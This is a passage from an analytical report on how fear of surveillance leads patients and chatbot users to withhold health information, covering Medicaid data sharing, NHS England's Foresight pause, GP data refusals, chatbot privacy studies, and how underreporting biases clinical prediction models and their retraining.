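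States send the federal government detailed monthly data on who enrols and what services they use, so they can change the privacy assurances on their forms more easily than the data they report. Utah's Medicaid website said that its emergency programme did not share information with immigration officials. The state removed that assurance on 23 January 2026, after KFF Health News asked about it that month. California's application still described immigration information as "confidential" on 3 February, and the state said it would revise its publications as necessary. Oregon Health & Science University gave patients a state question-and-answer document that did not directly say that ICE receives enrollees' information.

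Outdated assurances probably keep the data more complete for a while, because patients have no new reason to stay away or lie. But patients also take a risk they might have refused. If they only learn of the risk when a relative is arrested, they may trust the hospital less than if it had warned them. No study covered here has compared hospitals that warn patients with hospitals that don't.

### Why NHS England paused Foresight

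In England, doctors' organisations have objected to the use of records that the health service had already collected. Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure research environment, a controlled system that did not let them take records out. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023.

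Some of the data came from GP records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. In June 2025 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that anyone was using those records to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

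The objection was about permission and purpose. Neither organisation alleged that records had leaked or that the model made bad predictions. In its own statement, RCGP (2025) said it wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", and warned that a loss of trust would undermine the benefits of AI. This prediction is plausible, but the college offered no evidence that patients had started to withhold information because of Foresight.

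Whether the project went beyond its scope depends on what counts as Covid research. The team knew about the restriction, since a researcher's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that the data were available only for Covid-related research. NHS England's page describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" and lists uses beyond Covid as a future step. But the May 2025 press release promised predictions of heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses in general. If these count as Covid research because the pandemic affected them all, almost any study of health since 2020 would qualify, and the restriction would exclude very little.

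Much of the public account of what happened next comes from medConfidential, a campaign group hostile to the project, so the events are hard to establish. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it in September 2025 (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The group says this removed the basis of the complaint. It also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project, yet it describes the same findings as showing that the researchers had broken NHS England's rules. The investigation report appears not to be public, so outsiders cannot easily resolve the contradiction.

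medConfidential disputes the finding about who was in charge. It points to a preprint that the researchers released in August 2026, which tells people who want access to the data to contact Health Data Research UK first. That is weak evidence, since the organisation that answers enquiries need not be the one that makes decisions. The group's stronger complaint is that Foresight never went to NHS England's independent advisory group on data. Other projects that used the same internal approval route did go there after the controversy, and medConfidential says most of them had to improve their applications.

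According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had run initial evaluations, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) concludes that the project has no evidence of success. It would be fairer to say that nobody outside the team can check the evidence, but that still means nobody can say what patients lost through the pause.

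Foresight had not restarted by the time medConfidential wrote about the preprint. The group reports that the government has since issued a formal direction allowing wider use of the pandemic GP data. MediFormatica listed the plan in November 2025 as "GP Data for Consented Research". Judging by its name, it is for people who have agreed to join particular studies, so it would not cover Foresight's 57 million patients.

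Pausing the whole project did not skew its data, because it stopped the use of everyone's records at once. But developers could introduce bias if they turned to smaller datasets instead. According to the researcher's slides, an earlier version of Foresight was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London. Those patients are unlikely to resemble the population of rural Cumbria.

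### GP practices that refuse to share

Refusals by individual practices are more likely to skew a dataset. Each English GP practice is the data controller for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so its partners can turn down voluntary requests. In May 2026 the BMA urged practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for secondary uses. According to *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026), this was mainly a protest against a contract that the government had imposed on GPs. The union also wanted to show how much the health service relies on GP data, a bargaining tactic that has little to do with protecting patients.

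Privacy was part of the argument too. The chair of the BMA's GP committee objected to organisations "whose values may not align with the NHS", and another BMA statement mentioned Palantir and data breaches at UK Biobank, a large research database. In August the campaign group Just Treatment published replies that patients had received after asking their practices to keep data off Palantir's platform. One practice said it would refuse to share any data unless sharing was appropriate or required by law (Just Treatment, *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform*, 2026). The group chose which replies to publish, and neither those replies nor the BMA's appeal shows how many practices stopped sharing data.

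When a practice refuses to share data, the dataset loses all of that practice's patients. This would mostly make the dataset smaller if the refusing practices were spread evenly across the country, but if they were concentrated in cities with many migrants, a model would learn less about migrant patients even if none of them had opted out.

The government may take the decision about sharing records away from practices. Ali describes a proposal to shift control over records from clinicians to politicians, and BMA (2026) responded in May to press reports that a bill would order GPs and hospitals to share data. Compulsion would bring back the records of practices that refuse, but it could also lead patients to opt out themselves. Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs* reports that the BMA told local NHS boards in a July letter that it would help GPs remind patients of their right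 to opt out if it saw evidence of improper use.

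## Do people hold back from AI chatbots about their mental health?

When someone talks to a chatbot about her mental health, the record is her own words rather than a clinician's notes, so it lacks anything she leaves out. Researchers have found many people who hold things back from chatbots, and others who tell a chatbot what they have kept from their therapist. Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they do or would do. The few findings from real conversations suggest that people are more open than their answers imply.

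### Where a conversation can end up

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write by finding patterns in enormous amounts of text. The company that runs the chatbot stores its conversations with users and may use them to train later versions. A model could learn from these conversations how people describe a panic attack, for example, without a doctor entering a diagnosis. Training a model to flag suicidal users does require labels, but whoever labels the conversations can judge only by what the users typed.

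Many chatbots let users opt out of training, but opting out affects only later training. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues explain in *Hoovered up as a data point* that a trained model can keep traces of a conversation after the user deletes it, and that companies cannot feasibly retrain a model from scratch for every deletion. The rules can also vary within a single product. ChatGPT, for example, has different rules for synced medical records and for conversations about those records.

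Other people may read the conversations too. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers looked at chats in which users seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and that it might report an imminent threat to the police. At that time it was not reporting users who talked about harming themselves. Earlier that year, a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI had ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. This requirement lasted until September.

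Conversations also get out by accident. Tran, Lu and colleagues describe two cases in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. In December 2024 the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025 researchers discovered that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, some containing medical histories.

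### What people say they keep back

Kelly, White and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Key Drivers*, asked 216 Australians who had used ChatGPT to imagine asking it for health advice in four situations. Two involved physical health and two involved mental health, and only one of each kind included identifying details such as a name and age. Participants rated how likely they would be to upload the information, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

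The average was 3.20 for physical health and 2.84 for mental health. Identifying details made a bigger difference than the topic, since requests without them averaged 3.45 and requests with them averaged 2.59. All four averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were reluctant in all four categories.

The availability of other help probably doesn't explain the gap, since 82% of participants said they had an alternative to ChatGPT for mental health and 84% said so for physical health. Kelly and colleagues did not ask participants why they were reluctant, and stigma could explain the gap as well as surveillance fear could. The researchers also told all participants beforehand that ChatGPT stores what users enter to train future versions, which may have lowered all the scores. Many participants were first-year psychology students, and the survey ran in 2023 and early 2024,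 when using a chatbot for health advice was less familiar than it is now.

Malki and colleagues asked a similar question of 211 British adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Even if the information was relevant to what they were asking, 21% were not at all willing to share their health and medical history, and only 7% were very willing. A larger share, 33%, were not at all willing to share anything about their personal life and relationships, which a useful conversation about depression would often need along with medical history.

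Fear of a specific third party is clearest in interviews about reproductive health. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about the subject. Fifteen of the 18 were comfortable with or neutral about asking chatbots about reproductive health in general, but often less so about abortion. Of the nine who lived in states that ban abortion, six said they would avoid asking chatbots about it because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. Of the nine in other states, five had asked or would ask.

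Fear of prosecution can also affect questions about things that are legal. One participant, who lived in a state where abortion was legal, worried that if she asked a chatbot about abortion and later had a miscarriage, someone might read the old conversation as evidence that she had ended the pregnancy. Another, in Tennessee, which bans abortion, had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't because she "didn't want to share that", though she did not say with whom. Kaleva and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the proportions don't apply to American women in general. The study also excluded people who avoid chatbots altogether.

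The closest evidence for mental health comes from 21 interviews that Kwesi and colleagues held in 2024. Thirteen people worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats. Ten took steps to protect themselves, mostly by disguising who they were. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as a story about a 65-year-old in a book, and another was deliberately vague about when things had happened. The other 11 took no precautions. Some thought precautions were pointless, and some wanted immediate relief and worried less about later harm. Five hoped their data would help other people.

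Some of these precautions would damage training data more than others. Leaving out a name does almost no harm, but being vague about time does more, because two weeks of low mood and two years of it call for different advice. The woman who turned herself into a character still described her symptoms, though a model might learn to treat them as fiction. The damage is therefore probably smaller than "ten out of 21 held something back" suggests.

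### What people tell chatbots anyway

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 27% had used it for mental-health support.

Researchers often call this mismatch between concern and behaviour the "privacy paradox". Some of it may come from comparing different people. Since 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must have both considered chats sensitive and discussed health. By the same arithmetic, the overlap for mental-health support could be anywhere from 9% to 27%. People can also consider information sensitive without expecting anyone to misuse it. For example, they consider their medical records sensitive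 and still talk to their doctors.

More importantly, the survey recorded which topics people had discussed, not how candid they were. A man who asked ChatGPT for help with his anxiety but never mentioned that he drinks every morning would count among the 27%, and his conversation would still mislead a model about what was wrong with him. So the survey is good evidence only that privacy concerns don't stop people from raising health topics.

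Real conversations are better evidence of how much people disclose. Tran and colleagues cite studies of published chats in which users revealed health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers. Their own respondents reported less sexual role-play than researchers have found in chat logs. If people play down embarrassing uses in surveys, more than 27% may have talked to ChatGPT about their mental health.

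Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* that OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so this is about one in 800. The estimate shows that many people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but it can't be turned into a disclosure rate because nobody knows how many other users had such thoughts that week and didn't mention them.

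That behaviour also differs from what some users predict they would do. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental-health conditions and used chatbots for support. Several said chatbots were fine for everyday worries but they would want a human in a crisis. One said she would phone her GP if she were actively suicidal. She might, but OpenAI's figure suggests that many people in that state also tell ChatGPT.

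Some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed were more open with a chatbot than with a professional. A 23-year-old man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder had at first "actively withheld information" from his therapist, but felt freer with ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge him. Another man said he would find it very embarrassing to discuss sexual anxiety with a counsellor or a doctor, but not with Copilot. Eleven of the 20 interviewees valued being able to speak without being judged.

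This fits Levy and colleagues' finding that embarrassment was the most common reason for hiding depression, suicidal thoughts or violence from clinicians. Talking to a chatbot removes much of the embarrassment, but a company keeps the full transcript. Someone who is mainly ashamed may therefore tell a chatbot more than she tells her doctor. A pilot who mainly fears losing his licence has no such reason to open up, unless he believes that nobody can connect the chat to him. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed had all chosen to use chatbots, so their study leaves out people who chose not to.

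The way a chatbot responds can also lead people to disclose more. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe that it cared about them, but its detailed grasp of their situation and its useful advice still led them to reveal more than they otherwise would have. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Those experiments compared one style of chatbot with another, so they don't show that people tell a chatbot more than they tell a person. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment that compared AI with human doctors, in which people thought the AI posed less of a privacy risk, but that perception may not predict what they would tell each one.

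### After a privacy scare

If fear of surveillance makes people hold back, their conversations with chatbots should change when they learn that outsiders can see them. The nearest evidence is an analysis, cited by Tran and colleagues, of 2.5 million posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It found that users became more aware of privacy, and more sensitive about it, after reports of security incidents and after new features that raised privacy questions. But users wrote these posts for other people, and someone who complains about ChatGPT on Reddit may still tell it about her insomnia.

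None of these studies compared real chatbot conversations before and after a privacy scare. A chatbot company could do this with its own logs, for example from the weeks before and after the discovery in August 2025 that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations. It could count how many users mentioned suicidal thoughts and how many mentioned a harmless topic such as cooking. If both counts fell equally, people were probably using the chatbot less, but if only mentions of suicidal thoughts fell, they were probably avoiding the subject. The counts would miss people who kept talking about their mental health but became vaguer, unless researchers also examined how much detail each conversation contained.

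### Which uses of the data worry people?

People worry much less about companies training AI models on their chats than about some other uses of them. Malki and colleagues asked their British users how concerned they were about each of ten scenarios, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Only 9% chose 4 or 5 for a company using chats to train its models, and 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned. 29% chose 4 or 5 for the authorities using someone's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation, and 52% did for a company selling insights from a sick person's chats to advertisers.

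Tran and colleagues' survey seems to suggest the opposite. Each respondent read 30 short descriptions of someone receiving their ChatGPT conversations and rated how appropriate this was, from 0 to 100. The descriptions varied at random in seven ways, including who received the data and why. Ratings did not differ detectably between hospitals, insurance companies and government agencies. They were about four points lower when nobody had told the user about the data collection than when the user was asked for consent in advance, and about two points lower when personal details remained in the chats.

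Respondents may have disliked all of the sharing so much that the recipient hardly mattered. Even when an American hospital received anonymised chats with the user's consent, the average rating was only about 41. Respondents may also have struggled to keep track of seven changing details across 30 similar paragraphs. Another possible reason is that naming a government agency is different from describing a prosecution. Malki and colleagues' scenarios described what happened to the user, which may be why the answers to them varied more. If so, people react more to a concrete consequence than to the name of the organisation holding their data. Kaleva and colleagues' interviews fit that explanation, since participants became much more cautious about the one topic they thought could lead to prosecution.

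### Nine privacy controls

Kwesi and colleagues (2026) tested which protections might make people more willing to talk to a chatbot. They first examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security control. They then recruited 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, depression or a relationship problem. Participants then saw four of the nine controls, one at a time, and rated how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be. The seven-point scale ran from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

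The odds ratios in the table compare each control with the ability to delete a conversation. A ratio below 1 means that participants tended to rate the control lower than deletion. Chance could explain the difference where the ratio is 0.71 or higher.

| Control | Willingness to use | Sense of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
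| Delete account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Anonymous chat, not saved to history | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Keep chats private or make them shareable | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory of past chats on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process chats on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

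Willingness was highest with the two kinds of deletion and nearly as high with anonymous chat. It was lowest with the training opt-out and on-device processing, even though they can keep data away from a company in the first place. The type of problem people imagined discussing made no significant difference.

Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that the weaker controls "reduced" willingness, but the odds ratios show only that they did worse than deletion. Suppose a typical participant had an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, of saying that deletion would make her more willing to use the chatbot. Multiplying those odds by 0.31 gives 1.24 to 1 for the training opt-out, or a 55% chance. She would still be more likely than not to say that the opt-out would make her more willing.

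The participants' written comments help explain the ranking. Many did not understand on-device processing. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. The training opt-out seems to have alerted some people to a risk they hadn't considered, and they doubted that opting out would work. Others understood the opt-out but resented giving a company valuable data for free, which is more a complaint about fairness than a fear of surveillance.

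Participants' comments also show that they want to keep their conversations private from a range of people. Several worried about a spouse or relative picking up their phone, which an extra identity check would help prevent. One participant refused to use such a check because it could legally link them to the conversation. Another warned that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". A login check can't do much to keep conversations from the police, and the 2025 court order shows that deleting them may not either.

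About a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest. A similar number (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. Another 59 thought that no control could really protect them.

Nobody in the experiment told a chatbot anything, so it measured only intentions. Kwesi and colleagues defend this by citing a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behaviour on social networks and other online services. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone having a panic attack at night may not check the settings first. The experiment is better evidence of which controls people find appealing than of how much more they would reveal with those controls.

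### Why a 7% opt-out rate could still matter

Only 15 (7%) of the British users Malki and colleagues studied had opted out of having their chats train models. This is weak evidence that the rest were content, because only 29% knew they could opt out. About a quarter of those who knew had done so. The opt-out rate might rise if more people learned about the option, as it did for English medical records in 2021. It probably wouldn't reach a quarter of all users, though, since people who already knew about the setting may have looked for it because they were worried.

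In the same survey, 27% of respondents had removed sensitive information from what they typed, nearly four times as many as had opted out. Unless they also opted out, their conversations could still go into the training data without the sensitive parts.

As with NHS records, the opt-out rate could be low overall but much higher in a small group. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 20,000 (2%) talk about suicidal thoughts. If 40% of those 20,000 opt out, along with 6.4% of everyone else, the overall rate is still about 7%. But only 12,000 users who talk about suicidal thoughts remain in the training data, where they make up 1.3% of users. Such conversations would be about a third less common in the training data than in actual use.

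Giving the remaining 12,000 users more weight would correct that error but not others. Suppose 5,000 of the original 20,000 were afraid of losing their jobs if anyone found out, and 4,000 of those 5,000 opted out. People with that fear would fall from a quarter of the suicidal users to one in 12 of those left in the training data. Giving every remaining conversation the same extra weight would not change that proportion. The model would still have relatively few examples of suicidal people who are afraid to seek help because of their work, so it might keep advising them to tell their employer.

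These figures are invented, and none of the studies here reports opt-out rates by conversation topic. Like the NHS, the company could probably calculate these rates if its promises to users allow it, because it may still store opted-out users' conversations to run the service.

Deletion might skew the data in a similar way. In Kwesi and colleagues' experiment, 46% of the people who considered the option to delete conversations said they had already used it to remove emotionally sensitive chats. Only 14% of those who considered the training opt-out said they had used it in emotional conversations. If a company trains on the chats that remain, the most candid ones may be gone. If it trains on them before the user deletes them, the model may keep what it learned. Almost half of Malki and colleagues' participants thought that deleting their chats would remove the learned patterns from the model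 within days.

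## What do missing patients and missing answers do to a model?

A model trained on health records learns how often doctors record a condition, which can differ greatly from how often people have it. Simple probability shows how these two rates are related, and why some ways patients hide information harm a model more than others. Evidence from real models is more limited, and none of it is directly about fear of surveillance.

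### True risk and recorded rate

Take some patients who belong to the same group and look alike in the records, such as women in their thirties who report poor sleep. One of them can end up with a depression code because she has depression and it comes to light, or because a doctor gives her the code by mistake. If such mistakes never happen, then

recorded rate = true risk × disclosure rate.

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, derive the formula *R*(*x*, *g*) = *T*(*x*, *g*) × *D*(*x*, *g*) from the basic rules of probability. *R* is the recorded rate, *T* is the true risk and *D* is the disclosure rate. All three can depend on what the record contains about the patient, *x*, and on her group, *g*.

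The disclosure rate combines everything that can keep a true case out of the records. A patient who says nothing lowers it, and so does a doctor who doesn't ask or a clinic that doesn't test. The formula works the same way whether or not anyone is afraid, so studies of undertesting can be relevant to surveillance fear too.

Fear can also lead to wrong diagnosis codes. If a patient hides her depression and her doctor diagnoses chronic fatigue syndrome instead, her record becomes a missed case in the data for a depression model and a false case in the data for a fatigue model. The formula would then hold for depression but not for fatigue.

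### Equal need can look unequal

The table applies the formula to three invented patterns of disclosure.

| Pattern | Patients | True risk | Disclosure rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone discloses equally | Higher risk | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| | Lower risk | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| One group discloses less | Group A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| | Group B | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Severe cases disclose less | Higher risk | 40% | 50% | 20% |
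| | Lower risk | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

When all patients are equally likely to disclose, the predicted risks are too low but still in the right order. A clinic that phones the 100 patients with the highest scores will phone the same people as it would if everyone disclosed. But if the disclosure rate is 60%, a clinic that offers help to everyone above 20% will miss a patient whose true risk is 25%, because her predicted risk is 15%. The clinic could correct for this by lowering its cut-off to 12%, but only if it knew the disclosure rate.

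Suppose Groups A and B each have 10,000 members, and 1,000 people in each group are depressed. The records contain 900 cases from Group A and 600 from Group B. A health service that divided 150 counselling places in proportion to recorded cases would give 90 to Group A and 60 to Group B, although both groups need the same number.

This assumes that Group B's other 400 cases stay in the data as apparently healthy people. If they avoid care and have no records, the recorded rate is 600 out of 9,600, or 6.25%, still well below the true 10%. But if 40% of the whole group stays away out of fear, sick and well alike, the records contain 600 cases among 6,000 people, and the rate is correct at 10%. The model then has fewer examples to learn from, but avoidance biases the rate only if sick people avoid care more or less often than healthy ones.

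In the last pattern, the higher-risk patients get the lower score. This happens whenever disclosure falls by a larger factor than risk rises. Here the higher-risk patients have 1.6 times the risk of the others (40% ÷ 25%), but the others disclose 1.8 times as often (90% ÷ 50%). Among Australian police officers, the most ill declared 70% of their symptoms and the least ill declared 84%. With a disclosure gap of that size, two patients would be ranked in the wrong order only if their true risks were close, such as 40% and 35%. The police figures are only a rough guide because they describe symptoms rather than cases.

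### When only the mild cases stay away

Avoidance can also make a model predict too much illness. An emergency department that normally has 1,000 visits and 200 admissions a month has an admission rate of 20%. If 200 people with minor complaints stay away, the rate rises to 25% even though nobody is sicker.

A model trained on those months would learn that a typical visitor has a 25% chance of admission. Once the people with minor complaints came back, it would predict 250 admissions per 1,000 visits, and the hospital might keep 50 more beds free than it needed. The error would be smaller if the model's inputs included how ill each patient was on arrival, because a patient with a sprained ankle rarely needs a bed, no matter how many others with the same injury stay at home.

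This is one possible explanation for a rise in admission rates like the one in Los Angeles. The same 200 admissions could also mean that 40 seriously ill people stayed away while another 40 became sick enough to be admitted because they had waited. A model can't learn the difference from the hospital's records, because they don't cover the weeks when either group stayed away.

### Why testing on the same records misses the error

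Developers usually train a model on some of their records and test its predictions on the rest. One thing they check is calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For Group B, the model predicts 6% and the test records also show 6%, so it passes. In reality, Group B has about 1.67 cases for every one the model predicts.

A model that somehow predicted the true rate of 10% would do worse on this test, because the records show 6%. The developer would conclude that its predictions were too high and choose the other model.

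*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. The researchers used records from 186,449 UK Biobank members, who all gave blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor thought they needed a test. This let the researchers compare the records with the blood results. They trained some models on the diagnoses doctors recorded over the following years and others on the blood results.

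A model's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. For anaemia, the model trained on blood results had an AUROC 0.08 higher than the one trained on later diagnoses when tested against blood results, but 0.06 lower when tested against diagnoses made within five years. A developer with only the records would have picked the model that was worse at finding low haemoglobin. For diabetes, which doctors record quickly, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood test.

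Checking the same records more closely doesn't solve the problem. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes an audit that looks for errors among similar patients instead of across all patients at once. In a test on synthetic patient data, a model had no detectable overall error, but the audit found that it predicted too little illness in a subset containing a third of the data, where Black patients were over-represented. The audit improves on a single overall check, but it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it would find nothing wrong with a prediction of 6% for Group B.

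### What happens when developers retrain the model

When developers retrain a model on newer records, an earlier version of the model may have influenced those records. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. In the theory, a "distribution map" gives the data that will appear after a particular model goes into use. Retraining fits the next model to the data that appeared under the last one.

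Suppose a clinic uses the 6% prediction to plan its counselling, so Group B gets too little. Some members decide that disclosing depression brings risk and no help, and the disclosure rate falls from 60% to 45%. The group still has 1,000 depressed people, but the new records show depression in only 450 of them. The retrained model predicts 4.5% and passes its test again because the new test records also show 4.5%.

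Now suppose each one-point fall in predicted risk lowers the disclosure rate by five points. The drop from 6% to 4.5% then lowers disclosure from 45% to 37.5%, the next round lowers it to 33.75%, and it settles at 30%. If each one-point fall lowered disclosure by ten points instead, disclosure would fall from 45% to 30%, then to 15%, and then to zero.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general version of this result. Retraining settles at a stable point if the data's sensitivity to the model, ε, is less than γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much a change in the data shifts the slope of that error. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the five-point example, the distance halves each round.

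The model is still wrong after it settles, because it predicts the 3% shown in the records when the true rate is 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data that appear under the model never contradict it. They also point out that a model can reduce its error either by learning about people or by influencing them to produce data that are easier to predict. In the extreme case, a model that scared everyone into silence could predict that nobody was depressed and match the records perfectly.

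This account may blame the model too much. News about immigration officers or a data leak seems more likely than an unseen model to push disclosure down to 45%. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) allow for both causes by treating new data as a mixture in which a share 1 − α responds to the model and a share α changes for outside reasons, such as a new policy. If α is 1, there is no feedback loop, and retraining can keep up with slow changes but not with rapid, unpredictable ones. Changes to the rules on ICE's use of Medicaid data have been closer to the second kind.

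Retraining can improve a model's fit to the records without bringing its predictions closer to the truth. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied a model of prolonged opioid use to a veterans' health system where such use was more than twice as common. The model's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, then rose to 0.82 after retraining on the veterans' records. Retraining should have this effect when the patients really are different. If the patients are the same and are only disclosing less, retraining also improves the fit to the records, but it moves the predictions further from the truth.

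In medicine, performative effects usually come from treatment. A model flags a patient as likely to have a heart attack, her doctor prescribes statins, and she stays well. A new model trained on her record may underestimate the risk for patients like her. To avoid this, some researchers propose hold-out sets, groups of patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores, so that developers can retrain on data the model hasn't affected. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) defend the idea but accept that it may deprive those patients of useful information. They also warn that volunteers would probably not represent everyone else.

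Hold-out sets would do little to correct for surveillance fear, because the patients in them would read the same news as everyone else and leave the same things out. If people who distrust the health service also declined to volunteer, they would make up a smaller share of the hold-out set than of the ordinary records.

People who leave the data can also respond differently to a model's predictions from those who remain. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model can generalise when its predictions affect the people in its sample, the wider population or both. In the paper's worst case, the sample appears to confirm the predictions while the population contradicts them. This could happen to a clinic if only its trusting patients remained.

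### Can a developer correct for what people hide?

If the disclosure rate is known, dividing by it corrects the estimate. Group B's 6% divided by 0.6 gives the true 10%. The disclosure rate is hard to find, but an anonymous survey might help. The American soldiers' answers suggest that their named health check picked up only a quarter to a half of cases. But dividing a whole group's predictions by one number leaves their order unchanged, so the severely ill patient who was ranked below a healthier one stays there.

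No one can tell from the records alone how common an illness is. If 10% of patients have it and 60% of those disclose it, the recorded rate is 6%, the same as if 6% have it and all of them disclose it. Shanmugam and Pierson's method, PURPLE, instead estimates relative prevalence, or how many times as common a condition is in one group as in another.

Suppose Group B really has more depression than Group A because more of its members have severe symptoms. In both groups, 40% of people with severe symptoms and 5% of people with mild symptoms are depressed.

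| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with severe symptoms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People with mild symptoms | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| True cases | 850 | 1,200 |
| Disclosure rate | 90% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 765 | 720 |

Depression is 1.41 times as common in Group B as in Group A, but the recorded rate is slightly lower in Group B. PURPLE compares people with the same symptoms. Among those with severe symptoms, the recorded rate is 36% in Group A and 24% in Group B. Among those with mild symptoms, it is 4.5% in Group A and 3% in Group B. Group B's rate is two-thirds of Group A's at both symptom levels. If the same symptoms mean the same risk of depression in both groups, Group B's lower rate must come from a difference in disclosure.

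Applying Group A's recorded rates to Group B's symptoms gives 720 severe and 360 mild cases, 1,080 in total. Dividing that by Group A's 765 gives 1.41, the correct ratio. The 1,080 is still not the true number of cases, because Group A also hides some cases.

PURPLE fits a small neural network to thousands of possible symptoms at once. Shanmugam and Pierson tested it by inventing illnesses for patients in real hospital records, so that they knew the right answer. PURPLE was consistently more accurate than earlier methods, some of which gave ratios more than four times too high. They then applied it to women admitted to hospital from an emergency department, and estimated that intimate partner violence was about twice as common among those listed as legally unmarried, though nobody knows the true ratio for those women.

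PURPLE relies on three assumptions:

- Nobody has the code by mistake.
- Within a group, every true case is equally likely to get the code.
- People with the same recorded symptoms have the same risk whichever group they belong to.

Shanmugam and Pierson offer two checks on PURPLE's assumptions. The first compares PURPLE with a more flexible model in which symptoms can affect the chance of a diagnosis differently in each group. If the more flexible model fits the records better, at least one assumption is probably wrong. The second tests whether PURPLE predicts the recorded rate correctly within each group. They warn that passing both checks doesn't prove the assumptions true.

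Surveillance fear could break the second assumption without either check detecting it. Suppose that in both groups people with severe symptoms are half as likely to disclose as people with mild ones. Their disclosure rates are then 45% in Group A and 30% in Group B, and the recorded rates for severe symptoms fall to 18% and 12%. Group B's rate is still two-thirds of Group A's for both kinds of symptom, so PURPLE fits the records perfectly. But it now estimates 720 cases in Group B against 585 in Group A, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.41. If this happened only in Group B, the pattern would differ between the groups and the first check should detect it.

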